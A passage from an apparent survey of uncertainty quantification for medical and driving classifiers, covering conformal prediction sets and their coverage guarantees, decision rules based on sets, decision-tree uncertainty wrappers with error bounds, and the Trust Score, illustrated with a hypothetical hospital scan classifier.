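2. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up. With 99 scans and a 10% error rate, that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, compute 1 minus the probability of each class, and list every class for which the result is no higher than the threshold.

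If the 90th smallest score is 0.55, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.45. A patient with probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 gets the set {no bleed}, and one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 gets {no bleed, bleed}.

The "+ 1" in the second step corrects for the limited number of calibration cases. With 100 scans, the 90th smallest score would guarantee only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the procedure takes the 91st. With fewer than nine scans, no score is high enough for a 10% error rate, so every set must contain every class.

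### Why the guarantee holds

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the proof in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. It ranks the new patient's score for her true class together with the 99 calibration scores. Her score is still unknown, but if the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. When it is, it is no higher than the 90th lowest calibration score, so the prediction set includes her true class. Ties between scores can only raise the probability that the set includes it.

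The argument holds even if the classifier is poor. If the scores were random noise, the sets would contain randomly chosen classes, but enough of them to include the true one 90% of the time. A better classifier gives smaller sets at the same error rate.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that all cases are independent draws from one population. A hospital can still easily violate it, for instance by calibrating on adults and then scanning children. Bellotti and Zhao add that a programming error can also invalidate the guarantee, so they recommend checking set coverage on real cases.

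The choice of score also affects how well the sets cover hard and easy cases. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Their alternative score adds up the class probabilities, from the largest down, until it reaches the true class. It adapts better to difficulty and, in the form they give, never produces an empty set.

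### Credibility, confidence and unusual sets

The original theory also gives a p-value for each class in a single case. The p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new patient's score for that class, all divided by n + 1. A p-value of 0.03 for "bleed" would mean that 2 of the 99 calibration scans fitted their true class at least as badly as this scan fits "bleed". The prediction set at a 10% error rate consists of the classes with p-values above 0.10.

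*Hedging predictions in machine learning* condenses the p-values into two numbers. Credibility is the largest p-value. Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest, and is unrelated to the classifier's confidence score. For three made-up patients, the results might be:

| Probabilities (no bleed, bleed, tumour) | p-values | Set at 10% error | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.62, 0.01, 0.01 | {no bleed} | 0.62 | 0.99 |
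| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.01 | {no bleed, bleed} | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | empty | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The third patient's confidence of 0.94 means only that the runner-up class fits badly, and her low credibility of 0.08 shows that the best class does too. A p-value is not the probability that a class is correct, although *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a class as more likely to be correct the closer its p-value is to 1. At most 8% of patients who resemble the calibration cases have a credibility of 0.08 or less. Her scan is therefore unusual, and a doctor might check whether she moved or whether the classifier was meant for patients like her.

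An empty set doesn't mean that the patient has none of the listed conditions. At a 5% error rate, the third patient's set would be {no bleed, bleed}. Empty sets always miss the true class, so they count toward the permitted error. If 10% of all sets miss the true class and 4% of all sets are empty, the non-empty sets have an error rate of 6/96, or about 6.3%.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) assigns an empty prediction set the best possible worst-case value by mathematical convention, because the set contains no bad outcome. This is harmless in a proof, but software that treated an empty set as a favorable result would be dangerous. An operator should treat an empty set as a rejected output.

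A prediction set that contains every class always includes the right one, so it counts as a success when measuring coverage. But it is almost useless to a doctor, who learns from it only that the classifier can't narrow down the diagnosis.

With two classes, prediction sets can add very little to the predicted label. The hospital's original classifier was right on 900 of 1,000 scans, so at a 10% error rate its threshold would fall at a probability of about 0.5, and nearly every set would contain just the predicted label. At a 5% error rate, the sets for doubtful scans would contain both classes, and at 20% they would be empty.

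### An average over patients

The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. If the sets contain the true class for 95% of 900 adults and 45% of 100 children, they contain it for 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%. A doctor who relied on that 90% figure when treating a child would greatly overestimate how likely the set is to contain the true class.

Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Bellotti and Zhao come close to this when they interpret a patient's 95% prediction set of {B, D} as meaning that he has disease B or D with 95% probability. The 95% applies to the procedure over many patients, and the probability for this patient could be much lower.

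The error rate can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a set with one class and 300 get a set with all three. The full sets are never wrong, so if overall coverage is 90%, all 100 errors are among the 700 single-class sets. The error rate for those sets is 14.3%, and they are the ones a doctor is most likely to act on. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size and for each important group of patients, and looking at the lowest figure.

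The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn. Once it has drawn one, the true coverage is fixed and may be above or below 90%. With no ties, its distribution is known exactly:

set coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = (n + 1) × error rate, rounded down

With 99 calibration scans, coverage would be between about 83% and 95% at 19 out of 20 hospitals. With 1,000 scans, it would typically be between 88% and 92%. Halving the spread takes about four times as many scans.

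A hospital can protect itself against an unlucky sample by choosing a stricter threshold, but this makes the prediction sets larger. A hospital with 99 scans that uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th can be 97% sure that its true error rate is at most 10%, by a bound that Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

### Why no method can guarantee each patient's result

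A 90% guarantee for every individual scan would be better, but Vovk proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about how scans and diagnoses are related. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for practically every input, whatever the population, must include each class, right or wrong, with at least 90% probability. Its average set would contain at least 2.7 of the hospital's three classes, or at least 900 classes if there were 1,000.

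The reason is that no two scans are exactly alike, so the calibration data contain no copy of the new patient's scan. Whatever the correct diagnosis for scans exactly like hers, the hospital would expect to collect nearly the same data. A method that must satisfy the guarantee in every case therefore has no basis for leaving out any class. One way to satisfy it is to ignore the scans and list all three classes for a random nine patients in ten and none for the tenth.

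The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. If the only information about each patient were "sharp scan" or "blurred scan", the hospital could collect many identical cases of each type and measure the error rate for that type. Strong assumptions about the population can also make individual guarantees possible, but those guarantees depend on the assumptions being true.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for achievable guarantees that are stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage for each individual. One compromise would be to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups in advance. The hospital could achieve this by running the ordinary method at a 1% error rate, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect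 at most a tenth of it. But with 99 calibration scans, the threshold would then be the highest calibration score, and the sets could become very large. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), Barber and colleagues show that the problem remains inherently difficult even with relaxed aims like these.

### Partial remedies and their cost in data

If the hospital can name the groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately. The threshold for blurred scans would come only from blurred calibration scans, so the 90% guarantee would hold for blurred scans as well as sharp ones. However, only 200 of the hospital's 1,000 scans are blurred, so coverage for that group could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. Narrowing the range to 88–92% in each of ten groups would take about 10,000 labelled scans in total.

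Separate calibration by class is probably more urgent for the hospital, because a program that never reports a bleed can still have 90% overall coverage, just as it can have 90% overall accuracy. Vovk's method prevents this by comparing the new patient's score for "bleed" only with scores from scans of patients who had a bleed. At a 10% error rate, at least 90% of patients with a bleed would have "bleed" in their prediction set.

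Guaranteeing an error rate for a rare class requires labelling many cases. For a 1% error rate among patients with a bleed, the hospital needs 99 scans with a known bleed before it can leave "bleed" out of any set. If a tenth of patients have a bleed, it would need to label about 990 scans to find that many.

Distribution shift is harder to handle because it breaks exchangeability. Hullman and colleagues describe two approaches, one of which is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones, if the hospital knows how its patients have changed. Suppose blurred scans rise from 20% to 50% of the total. Each blurred calibration scan would then count 2.5 times and each sharp one 0.625 times. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted scans would be equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones. The weighting works only if the classifier still performs as before on both blurred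 and sharp scans.

The other approach adjusts the threshold as the true diagnoses come in. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses an update rule for this. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the rule raises the threshold by 0.045 after each set that misses the true class and lowers it by 0.005 after each set that contains it. The rises and falls balance out when one set in ten is wrong. This requires no assumption about how the data change, but it needs the correct diagnosis soon after each case, which a hospital often won't have. The error rate could also be far above 10% for a while after a new scanner arrives.

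### How should a doctor act on a set?

Suppose the set is {no bleed, bleed}, and a missed bleed is four times as bad as a false alarm. With a calibrated probability, the doctor could act whenever the risk of a bleed exceeds 20%. She can't tell from the set which class is more likely.

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is therefore underdefined for anyone who wants to minimise average loss. They describe several strategies, which can lead to different decisions for this patient:

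- A doctor who has kept records might know that 30% of past patients with this set had a bleed, so she would act.
- A doctor who starts from the 10% base rate and uses the set only to exclude classes would stay at 10%, because this set excludes nothing. She would not act.
- A doctor who treats all listed classes as equally likely would put the risk at 50% and act.

The record-keeper makes the best use of the set, but she relies on how often each set occurs with each diagnosis and hardly needs the coverage guarantee. A doctor who knew exactly how scans relate to diagnoses wouldn't need the set at all. Hullman and colleagues note that the other strategies can do better or worse than ignoring the set, depending on the situation.

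They don't conclude that hospitals should avoid prediction sets. A set may remind a busy doctor of a diagnosis she would have overlooked, and its size can be informative even when the guarantee fails. They also point out that probabilities lose their clear advantage when the doctor has information the classifier lacks, such as what the patient told her.

#### The case for guarding against the worst

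Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that sets are the right format for a decision maker who wants the highest level of benefit she can count on with, say, 90% probability, rather than the best average result. This level is called value at risk in finance. If she knows only the set and its coverage, her best rule is to find each action's worst outcome among the classes in the set and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

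Their main experiment used chest X-rays. For a patient whose set is {normal, COVID-19}, their table of benefits gives:

| Action | If normal | If COVID-19 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The rule selects additional testing. A doctor who knew that the chance of COVID-19 was 10% and wanted the highest average benefit would take no action, because that has an expected benefit of 9.0, compared with 4.4 for testing.

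Kiyani and colleagues also prove that this decision maker does as well with sets as someone who knows the full probabilities, as long as the sets are designed for her particular benefits. In the experiment, acting on calibrated probabilities led to no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Their method reduced this to below 10% at a 2% error rate, while the average benefit fell by less than 5%. However, the researchers built the table with help from an AI system, and its numbers are illustrative. A hospital would have to agree on its own table.

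#### Outcomes outside the set

The worst-case rule ignores every class that is not in the set, even though the true class may be one of them up to 10% of the time. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct for this. With an error rate of α, they give each action the following worst-case expected loss:

loss = worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

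The second term applies only if the loss outside the set is larger. In the high-stakes version of the X-ray task, taking no action has a loss of 0 for a healthy patient and up to 100 for a sick one, while testing a healthy patient has a loss of 6. If the set is {normal} and α is 10%, the corrected rule assigns a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 to taking no action and 6 to testing, so it selects testing. The original rule selects taking no action. If α is below 6%, both rules select taking no action.

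With the original costs, the corrected method made fewer critical mistakes than the method of Kiyani and colleagues but had a slightly higher average loss. With the high-stakes costs, it almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss stayed low at error rates where the older method's loss rose sharply. Acting on calibrated probabilities still did about as well on average loss, which supports the view of Hullman and colleagues that probabilities suit people who care about averages. The optimality proof assumes 90% coverage for each input, which Vovk showed is unattainable in general. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the corrected rule than the theorem is.

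The decision is more complicated when a patient's outcome depends on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* uses a separate set of likely outcomes for each possible action and examines what kind of guarantee would justify the worst-case rule in this setting. This complication doesn't arise in the two X-ray studies because the doctor's actions don't change the diagnosis.

The worst-case argument is convincing when someone has set a limit on how often harm may occur and can rate how bad each outcome is. A doctor who has no agreed table of benefits, or who must weigh a rare disaster against many small harms, still has no single best way to use the prediction set.

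### Sets designed around experts

In Noorani and colleagues' method, an expert such as a doctor first lists the diagnoses she considers plausible, and the system then removes unlikely ones and adds any she may have overlooked. They prove that using two thresholds, one for classes on the doctor's list and another for the rest, gives the smallest sets. For example, the system might keep listed classes with a probability of at least 0.05 and add others with a probability of at least 0.40. If the doctor lists "no bleed" and "tumour" and the classifier's probabilities are 0.50 for "no bleed", 0.49 for "bleed" and 0.01 for "tumour", the final set is {no bleed, bleed}.

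Each threshold has its own guarantee. When the true diagnosis is on the doctor's list, the system removes it at no more than a chosen rate, and when the doctor has missed it, the system adds it at no less than a second chosen rate. Both guarantees hold on average, as in ordinary conformal prediction. Calibration requires cases for which doctors have already written lists. If doctors miss the true diagnosis in 5% of cases, the hospital needs about 180 labelled cases to get the nine misses required for a 90% recovery rate, and many more for that rate to be reliable.

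In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, Noorani and colleagues could choose the two rates so that the joint sets had higher coverage than either the human's or the system's own sets, were smaller, or both. Doctors may change how they write their lists as they get used to the system, which would break exchangeability, so they also developed the version that continually adjusts its thresholds.

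In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use the prediction set to decide whose opinion to count. Their algorithm leaves out experts whose first answer is not in the set, then selects from the rest using each person's record of confusing one class with another. The chosen experts must then pick a class from the set, and the system combines their answers, typically by majority vote. In simulations using human labels for photographs, this method was more accurate than choosing experts at random or siding with the majority.

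When experts must choose from the set, they cannot give the right answer if the true class is missing, which is a serious drawback in medicine. A team using sets with 90% coverage can therefore be right at most 90% of the time, however skilled its members are. Paat and Shen prove that sets improve their lower bound on accuracy, but the proof assumes an error rate of zero. This avoids the problem but would usually require sets too large to be of much help.

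## Error bounds tied to named operating conditions

A prediction set gives the doctor a list of classes. She may prefer a single label, with a limit on how often such labels are wrong and a reason for that limit. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced a method for this. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that treats the classifier as a black box. For each output, it reports an upper bound on the error rate under the current conditions, such as rain or darkness. *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) uses the same name for an unrelated method, a neural network that learns to estimate the uncertainty in another model's class probabilities, without named conditions or an error bound.

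### How the wrapper arrives at a bound

Building and using a wrapper takes four steps:

1. Engineers list factors that could make an input harder to classify and find a way to measure each one. For rain, this could be the car's rain sensor or a small network trained to detect rain in the image.
2. They run the classifier on labelled cases and record which outputs were right. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the factors. At each step it picks the question that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. Every case ends up in one group, called a leaf.
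3. They pass fresh calibration data through the finished tree, count the errors in each leaf, and compute an upper bound on that leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. In use, the wrapper measures the factors for a new case, finds its leaf and reports the leaf's bound.

The third step needs fresh cases because the algorithm chose the tree's questions to fit the earlier cases. The calibration cases must also resemble those in actual use, but the cases used to build the tree need not. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a simulated test of pedestrian detection. The test varied the weather evenly to build the tree, so that the tree covered rare conditions well, but drew the calibration weather from ten years of German records.

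The hospital's tree could have a single split, on whether the scan is blurred. If the hospital's 1,000 scans serve as calibration data, the leaf for sharp scans has 40 errors in 800 cases and the leaf for blurred scans has 60 in 200. At 99% confidence, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives upper bounds on the error rate of 7.1% for sharp scans and 38% for blurred ones, compared with observed rates of 5% and 30%.

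The 99% confidence level means that if many hospitals each drew their own calibration sample, at least 99% of them would get a bound no lower than the leaf's true error rate. The usual conformal guarantee is an average over calibration samples, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that applies to a single calibrated predictor. The wrapper's confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so with 20 leaves at 99% each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 20%.

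*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. The wrapper gave the best-calibrated error estimates for single labels, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. Combining the two gave prediction sets that adapted best to easy and hard cases.

### Checking that the case is in scope

All the calibration cases come from within the classifier's intended scope, so the leaf bounds don't apply outside it. A separate part of the wrapper therefore estimates the probability that a case is out of scope. *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the car's GPS position for this in a recogniser of German traffic signs.

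Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, which is that every output there is wrong. If s is the probability of being out of scope and u is the leaf's bound, it follows that:

combined bound = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − u)

For a sharp scan with u = 7.1% and a 2% chance of being out of scope, the combined bound is 9.0%. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives an example in which the classifier reports a speed limit of 50. At 99.99% confidence, the error bound is 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain in Germany, and 100% in New York.

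Scope is harder to check when it doesn't depend on location. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) builds on SafeML, a monitor that compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data and accepts or rejects the batch. The paper converts this verdict into an uncertainty estimate between 0 and 1 that a wrapper could use. On artificial driving data, the method needed a batch of about 140 samples, so the estimate describes a stretch of driving rather than a single image. The estimate is not a bound, and it is exactly zero whenever a batch is closer to the training data than any batch seen in development.

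### How much an error-free record can prove

The bound is easiest to derive for a leaf with no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 99% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 1%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

With 200 error-free cases, the bound is 2.3%. For small error rates, the number of cases needed is about 4.6 divided by the bound:

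| Bound at 99% confidence | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion |

A single error raises the number of cases needed for a 1% bound from 459 to 662. A higher confidence level also requires more cases. At 99.99% confidence, the 0.2% bound in the traffic-sign example would require about 4,600 error-free cases in dry weather alone.

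Testing cannot be the only evidence of safety for the most critical uses. Airliner designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Suppose a classifier made one decision an hour and any wrong output could bring down the aircraft. Engineers would need 4.6 billion independent, error-free cases for every leaf, which would take 146 years to check at one per second. If an independent safeguard stopped all but one in 1,000 wrong outputs, they would still need 4.6 million cases per leaf. A bound from calibration data can realistically support a claim of one error in a hundred or a thousand, so the design of the system around the classifier has to provide the remaining safety.

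Such bounds can also set a rejection threshold. *COIN* (2025) applies them to the answers of large general-purpose AI models. For each candidate threshold, it computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the user's limit.

### The blood-cell study

Jöckel and colleagues tested the wrapper in medicine, whereas most earlier published tests had used traffic images. They applied it to flow cytometry, in which blood cells pass a laser one at a time and fluorescent markers on each cell light up. Specialists normally identify the cell types by hand, drawing boundaries on plots of one marker's brightness against another's. The researchers trained four small neural networks to do this, one for lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and one each for B cells, T cells and natural killer cells, which are types of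 lymphocyte. They built a wrapper around each network.

The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 cells each. The researchers used 33 donors' samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. They tried five kinds of factor:

- the brightness of the markers that specialists use for that cell type
- how crowded the plot is around the cell
- the share of cells in the same cluster that got the same label
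- the cell's percentile rank for brightness within its sample
- the network's own output, used either as a factor or to split the cells between two trees

They set the confidence level at 99% and removed leaves with fewer than 200 calibration cells for lymphocytes, or 50 for the other cell types. Even a leaf of 50 cells with no errors has an error bound of 8.8%.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Overall error rate for every cell | Marker brightness only | Best version |
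|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.00468 | 0.00311 | 0.00255 |
| Natural killer cells | 0.00656 | 0.00511 | 0.00429 |

Crowding gave the best result for lymphocytes, and crowding combined with clusters gave the best result for natural killer cells, both with two trees. In both of these versions, however, the part of the Brier score caused by underestimating the error rate was slightly larger than with brightness alone. Percentile ranks made the estimates for natural killer cells worse than brightness alone. The extra factors didn't help for B and T cells, which the networks already identified very accurately.

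Doctors usually need the proportion of each cell type rather than the label of each cell, so the researchers added up the bounds. Suppose a network labels 2,000 of 10,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an error bound of 2% each, and the other 8,000 as something else, with a bound of 0.5% each. Up to 40 of the 2,000 may be wrong, and up to 40 of the others may be missed lymphocytes, so the range for the lymphocyte count is 1,960 to 2,040. In the test samples, this range tended to be wider where the network's count was visibly off.

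The researchers then coloured each cell on the specialists' usual plots by its uncertainty, and discussed three samples:

- In sample 26, the uncertain cells lay where the hand-drawn boundary disagreed with the network. The researchers judged that the network was right and the boundary was inaccurate.
- In sample 28, two cell populations overlapped. Sorting by hand would not have helped, and the remedy was a new blood sample or different markers.
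- In sample 18, the network was wrong. The wrapper marked the right cluster but missed many of the wrong cells in it, and the range for the whole sample was too narrow.

These examples show that a plot can help distinguish a bad input from a bad classifier, which a single number cannot do. But the researchers interpreted the plots themselves while they could see the hand-drawn answers, and did not test whether other specialists would reach the same conclusions from the colours alone.

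#### Are cells from one donor independent?

The error bound assumes independent cases, and cells from one donor share the same blood, the same staining and the same hand-drawn boundaries. Jöckel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it as one reason for the failure on sample 18. A standard formula shows how much it can matter:

equivalent number of independent cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

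Here n is the number of cells, m is the number per donor, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two cells from the same donor. The calibration data had 2.3 million cells from 33 donors. If ρ were only 0.01, those cells would provide about as much information as 3,300 independent cells.

A doctor also needs to know how often the network fails on a whole sample, as it did on sample 18. Each donor counts as one case in that estimate. Even if the network had failed on none of the 33 calibration samples, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence would be 13%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 459 donors without a failure. Jöckel and colleagues consider it nearly impossible in practice to analyse enough blood samples for the cells to be independent. The donors were also all healthy, so the study provides little evidence about patients with immune disorders, whom such tests are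 often meant to diagnose.

### Several images of the same object

Dependence is just as much of a problem when a car approaching a sign photographs it repeatedly. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, using 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images with simulated rain, darkness, dirt and six other defects. Taking the majority vote of the predictions so far cut the average error rate over ten images from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth image, the error rate was 3.69%.

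The uncertainty of the majority's answer depends on whether the errors are independent. If three images each have a 10% chance of a wrong output and the errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if mud covers the sign, they will probably all be wrong together, and the chance that all three are wrong stays close to 10%. In the experiment, multiplying the probabilities made the estimates badly overconfident. Using the highest uncertainty estimate in the series was safe but too pessimistic. Using the lowest was somewhat overconfident, because it tends to pick an estimate that happens to be too low.

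Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree four new factors that describe the series: the share of outputs that agree with the majority, the number of images so far, the number of different outputs, and the summed certainty of the outputs that agree. The Brier score for the majority answer fell from 0.0498 to 0.0356, and the agreement share and summed certainty were enough for this. The new wrapper reported its lowest bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, for 65.9% of cases.

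That bound may be too optimistic. The calibration images came from only 392 series, each repeated under 28 simulated conditions. In the extreme case where the outputs for each sign are all right or all wrong, there would be only 392 independent cases, and no leaf could have a bound below 1.7% at that confidence level. The estimates were not overconfident on the test images, but those images came from the same benchmark and simulation.

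### Jumps at the boundaries

A decision tree can give nearly identical cases very different error bounds. If the hospital's tree splits scans at a blur score of 0.50, a scan at 0.49 has a bound of 7.1% and one at 0.51 has a bound of 38%. Each bound is valid for the average error in its leaf, but a doctor would reasonably find the difference odd.

Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth the jumps in estimates for pedestrian detection. One was a random forest, which averages many trees, and the other four let a case near a boundary belong partly to both sides. All five gave smoother estimates, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122). The other four scored between 0.136 and 0.163.

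They also report that the softer methods were far more overconfident, but this may be partly an artefact. A tree gives thousands of cases the same estimate, whereas a softer method can give almost every case its own. Splitting the Brier score by exact estimate then produces groups of a single case, which, like very narrow bins, make even a good estimate look miscalibrated. For one of the softer methods, miscalibration made up 0.16238 of a total score of 0.16239, as one would expect from such small groups.

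A better reason to keep the single tree is that an inspector can check a leaf's bound by counting the errors in that leaf. This doesn't work for a blended estimate, which doesn't correspond to any fixed group of cases.

### Checking for parts of the object

Engineers can also name features that should be present if the output is right. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network that finds people in photographs. Separate detectors check for a face, a palm and legs. If at least 70% of a detected feature lies within the area marked as a person, the overlap adds to the trustworthiness score. The system accepts the network's detection if the total score passes a threshold.

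On two sets of photographs, this raised precision (the share of accepted detections that were right) by about 20% compared with the network's confidence score, averaged over all confidence thresholds. That average overstates the benefit at high thresholds, where the gain disappeared. At low thresholds, where the network accepts many doubtful detections, the gain was about 40%. The researchers also tuned the trustworthiness threshold separately at each confidence threshold.

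The trustworthiness score's F1, which combines precision with the share of real people found, depended heavily on the list of features. With only the face detector, it was lower than the confidence score's F1. Adding palms raised it slightly, but it exceeded the confidence score's F1 only once the list included legs. A person in a long coat, seen from behind with hands in pockets, could still fail every check.

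The trustworthiness score is easy to explain ("no face, palm or legs found") but doesn't measure how often similar detections are wrong. Most of the feature detectors are themselves neural networks, so fog that causes errors in the main network may cause errors in them too. A wrapper could use the same checks as factors in its tree, which would give each combination of visible features its own error bound.

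### What named conditions add and what they miss

A doctor who sees a named condition such as blur knows to repeat the scan, which a score of 0.93 alone would not suggest. Named conditions also let a radiologist who knows nothing about neural networks object that the tree leaves one out, such as metal implants.

If the tree omits a factor that affects the error rate, the bound can hide a serious problem. Suppose 80 of the hospital's 800 sharp scans show metal implants, and 24 of the 40 errors are among them. The error rate is 30% with an implant and 2.2% without, but every sharp scan gets the same bound of 7.1%. The bound is valid for sharp scans as a whole. If the share of patients with implants then doubles, the error rate for sharp scans rises to 7.8%, which exceeds the bound for the whole leaf, although neither the classifier nor the blur has changed.

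The scope check might catch such a change, but only if someone has chosen a measure that responds to it. Neither the blood-cell study nor the traffic-sign study included a scope check, because all their cases were in scope by design. Collecting more data helps only slowly. Kläs notes that the input defects with the largest effect may be rare in a representative sample and hard to collect. Simulation can supply more examples, but only of defects the engineers have already thought of.

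Adding the classifier's confidence score to the tree could help if the score tends to be lower for scans with implants. The hospital can also keep counting errors in each leaf after installation, if staff learn the true diagnoses. If the classifier got 20 of the next 150 sharp scans wrong, the true error rate would almost certainly be above 7.1%, since a rate at or below that bound would produce that many errors less than 1% of the time. The staff could then look for something those 20 scans have in common.

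## Distance between a new case and the training data

Distance metrics measure how far a new case lies from labelled cases, usually the training data. They assume that a classifier is more likely to be wrong about inputs that differ from those it learned from. Unlike an uncertainty wrapper, they don't depend on someone having thought to list conditions such as blur.

### The Trust Score

The Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class. It treats the classifier as a black box. Suppose the hospital describes each scan by a few measurements, such as the size and brightness of its brightest region, so that it can compute a distance between any two scans. The score then takes three steps:

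1. Drop the sparsest cases of each class. For every "bleed" scan, measure the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour among the "bleed" scans, and drop a chosen fraction of the scans with the largest distances. Do the same for "no bleed".
2. Measure the distance from the new scan to the nearest remaining scan of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining scan of any other class.
3. Divide the second distance by the first.

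If the patient's scan is 2 units from the nearest "no bleed" scan and 6 from the nearest "bleed" scan, an output of "no bleed" scores 6/2 = 3. An output of "bleed" would score 2/6, or 0.33. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

The first step keeps stray cases from distorting the score. Suppose someone mislabelled a healthy scan as "bleed", and it lies 0.5 units from the patient's scan. If it stayed in the data, the score would fall from 3 to 0.25. A mislabelled scan usually lies far from the other scans with its label, so the first step would probably drop it.

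The score is easy to explain, because the doctor can look at the nearest scan with each label. But the hospital would need calibration data to find out how often outputs with a score of 3 are wrong. The ratio also doesn't show how far away the labelled cases are. A child's scan that lies 20 units from the nearest "no bleed" scan and 60 from the nearest "bleed" scan also scores 3, although it resembles neither. The Trust Score therefore measures whether the classifier agrees with the nearest labelled cases, not whether the new case resembles them. The SPROUT monitor includes a related check on whether neighbouring cases agree.

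### What its theorem proves

The best possible classifier outputs the most probable class for whatever measurements it receives. Jiang and colleagues prove a result about agreement with this ideal. With enough labelled cases, and with high probability, the following holds for every new case:

score < 1 − γ: the output differs from the best classifier's

score > 1 / (1 − γ): the output matches the best classifier's

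Here γ is a margin that depends on how cleanly the classes separate. If γ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means disagreement, a score above 1.25 means agreement, and the theorem doesn't cover scores in between. With limited data, the range it doesn't cover is wider.

An output that matches the best classifier's can still be wrong. If 60% of patients with certain measurements have no bleed, the best classifier outputs "no bleed" for all of them and is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees only that the score can identify an unreasonable decision, not that it can predict misclassification.

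The theorem also assumes much of what the doctor wants to know, namely that if a case is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by the margin γ, the closer class is more probable. The proof then shows that a sample of labelled cases is enough to locate those regions. If the hospital's measurements don't capture what distinguishes a bleed, the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

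### Why it weakens with many measurements

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five standard data sets with relatively few measurements per case, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The score identified both right and wrong outputs more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as they trained a network for longer and the network became more accurate.

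On images, the score gave little or no improvement over confidence. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs, computing distances from the networks' internal layers instead of the raw pixels. They call the result on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, "essentially a negative result". *ShiftGuard* (2026) also reports no advantage for distance in a test on ten classes of images, with an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.822 for a feature distance and 0.923 for the confidence score.

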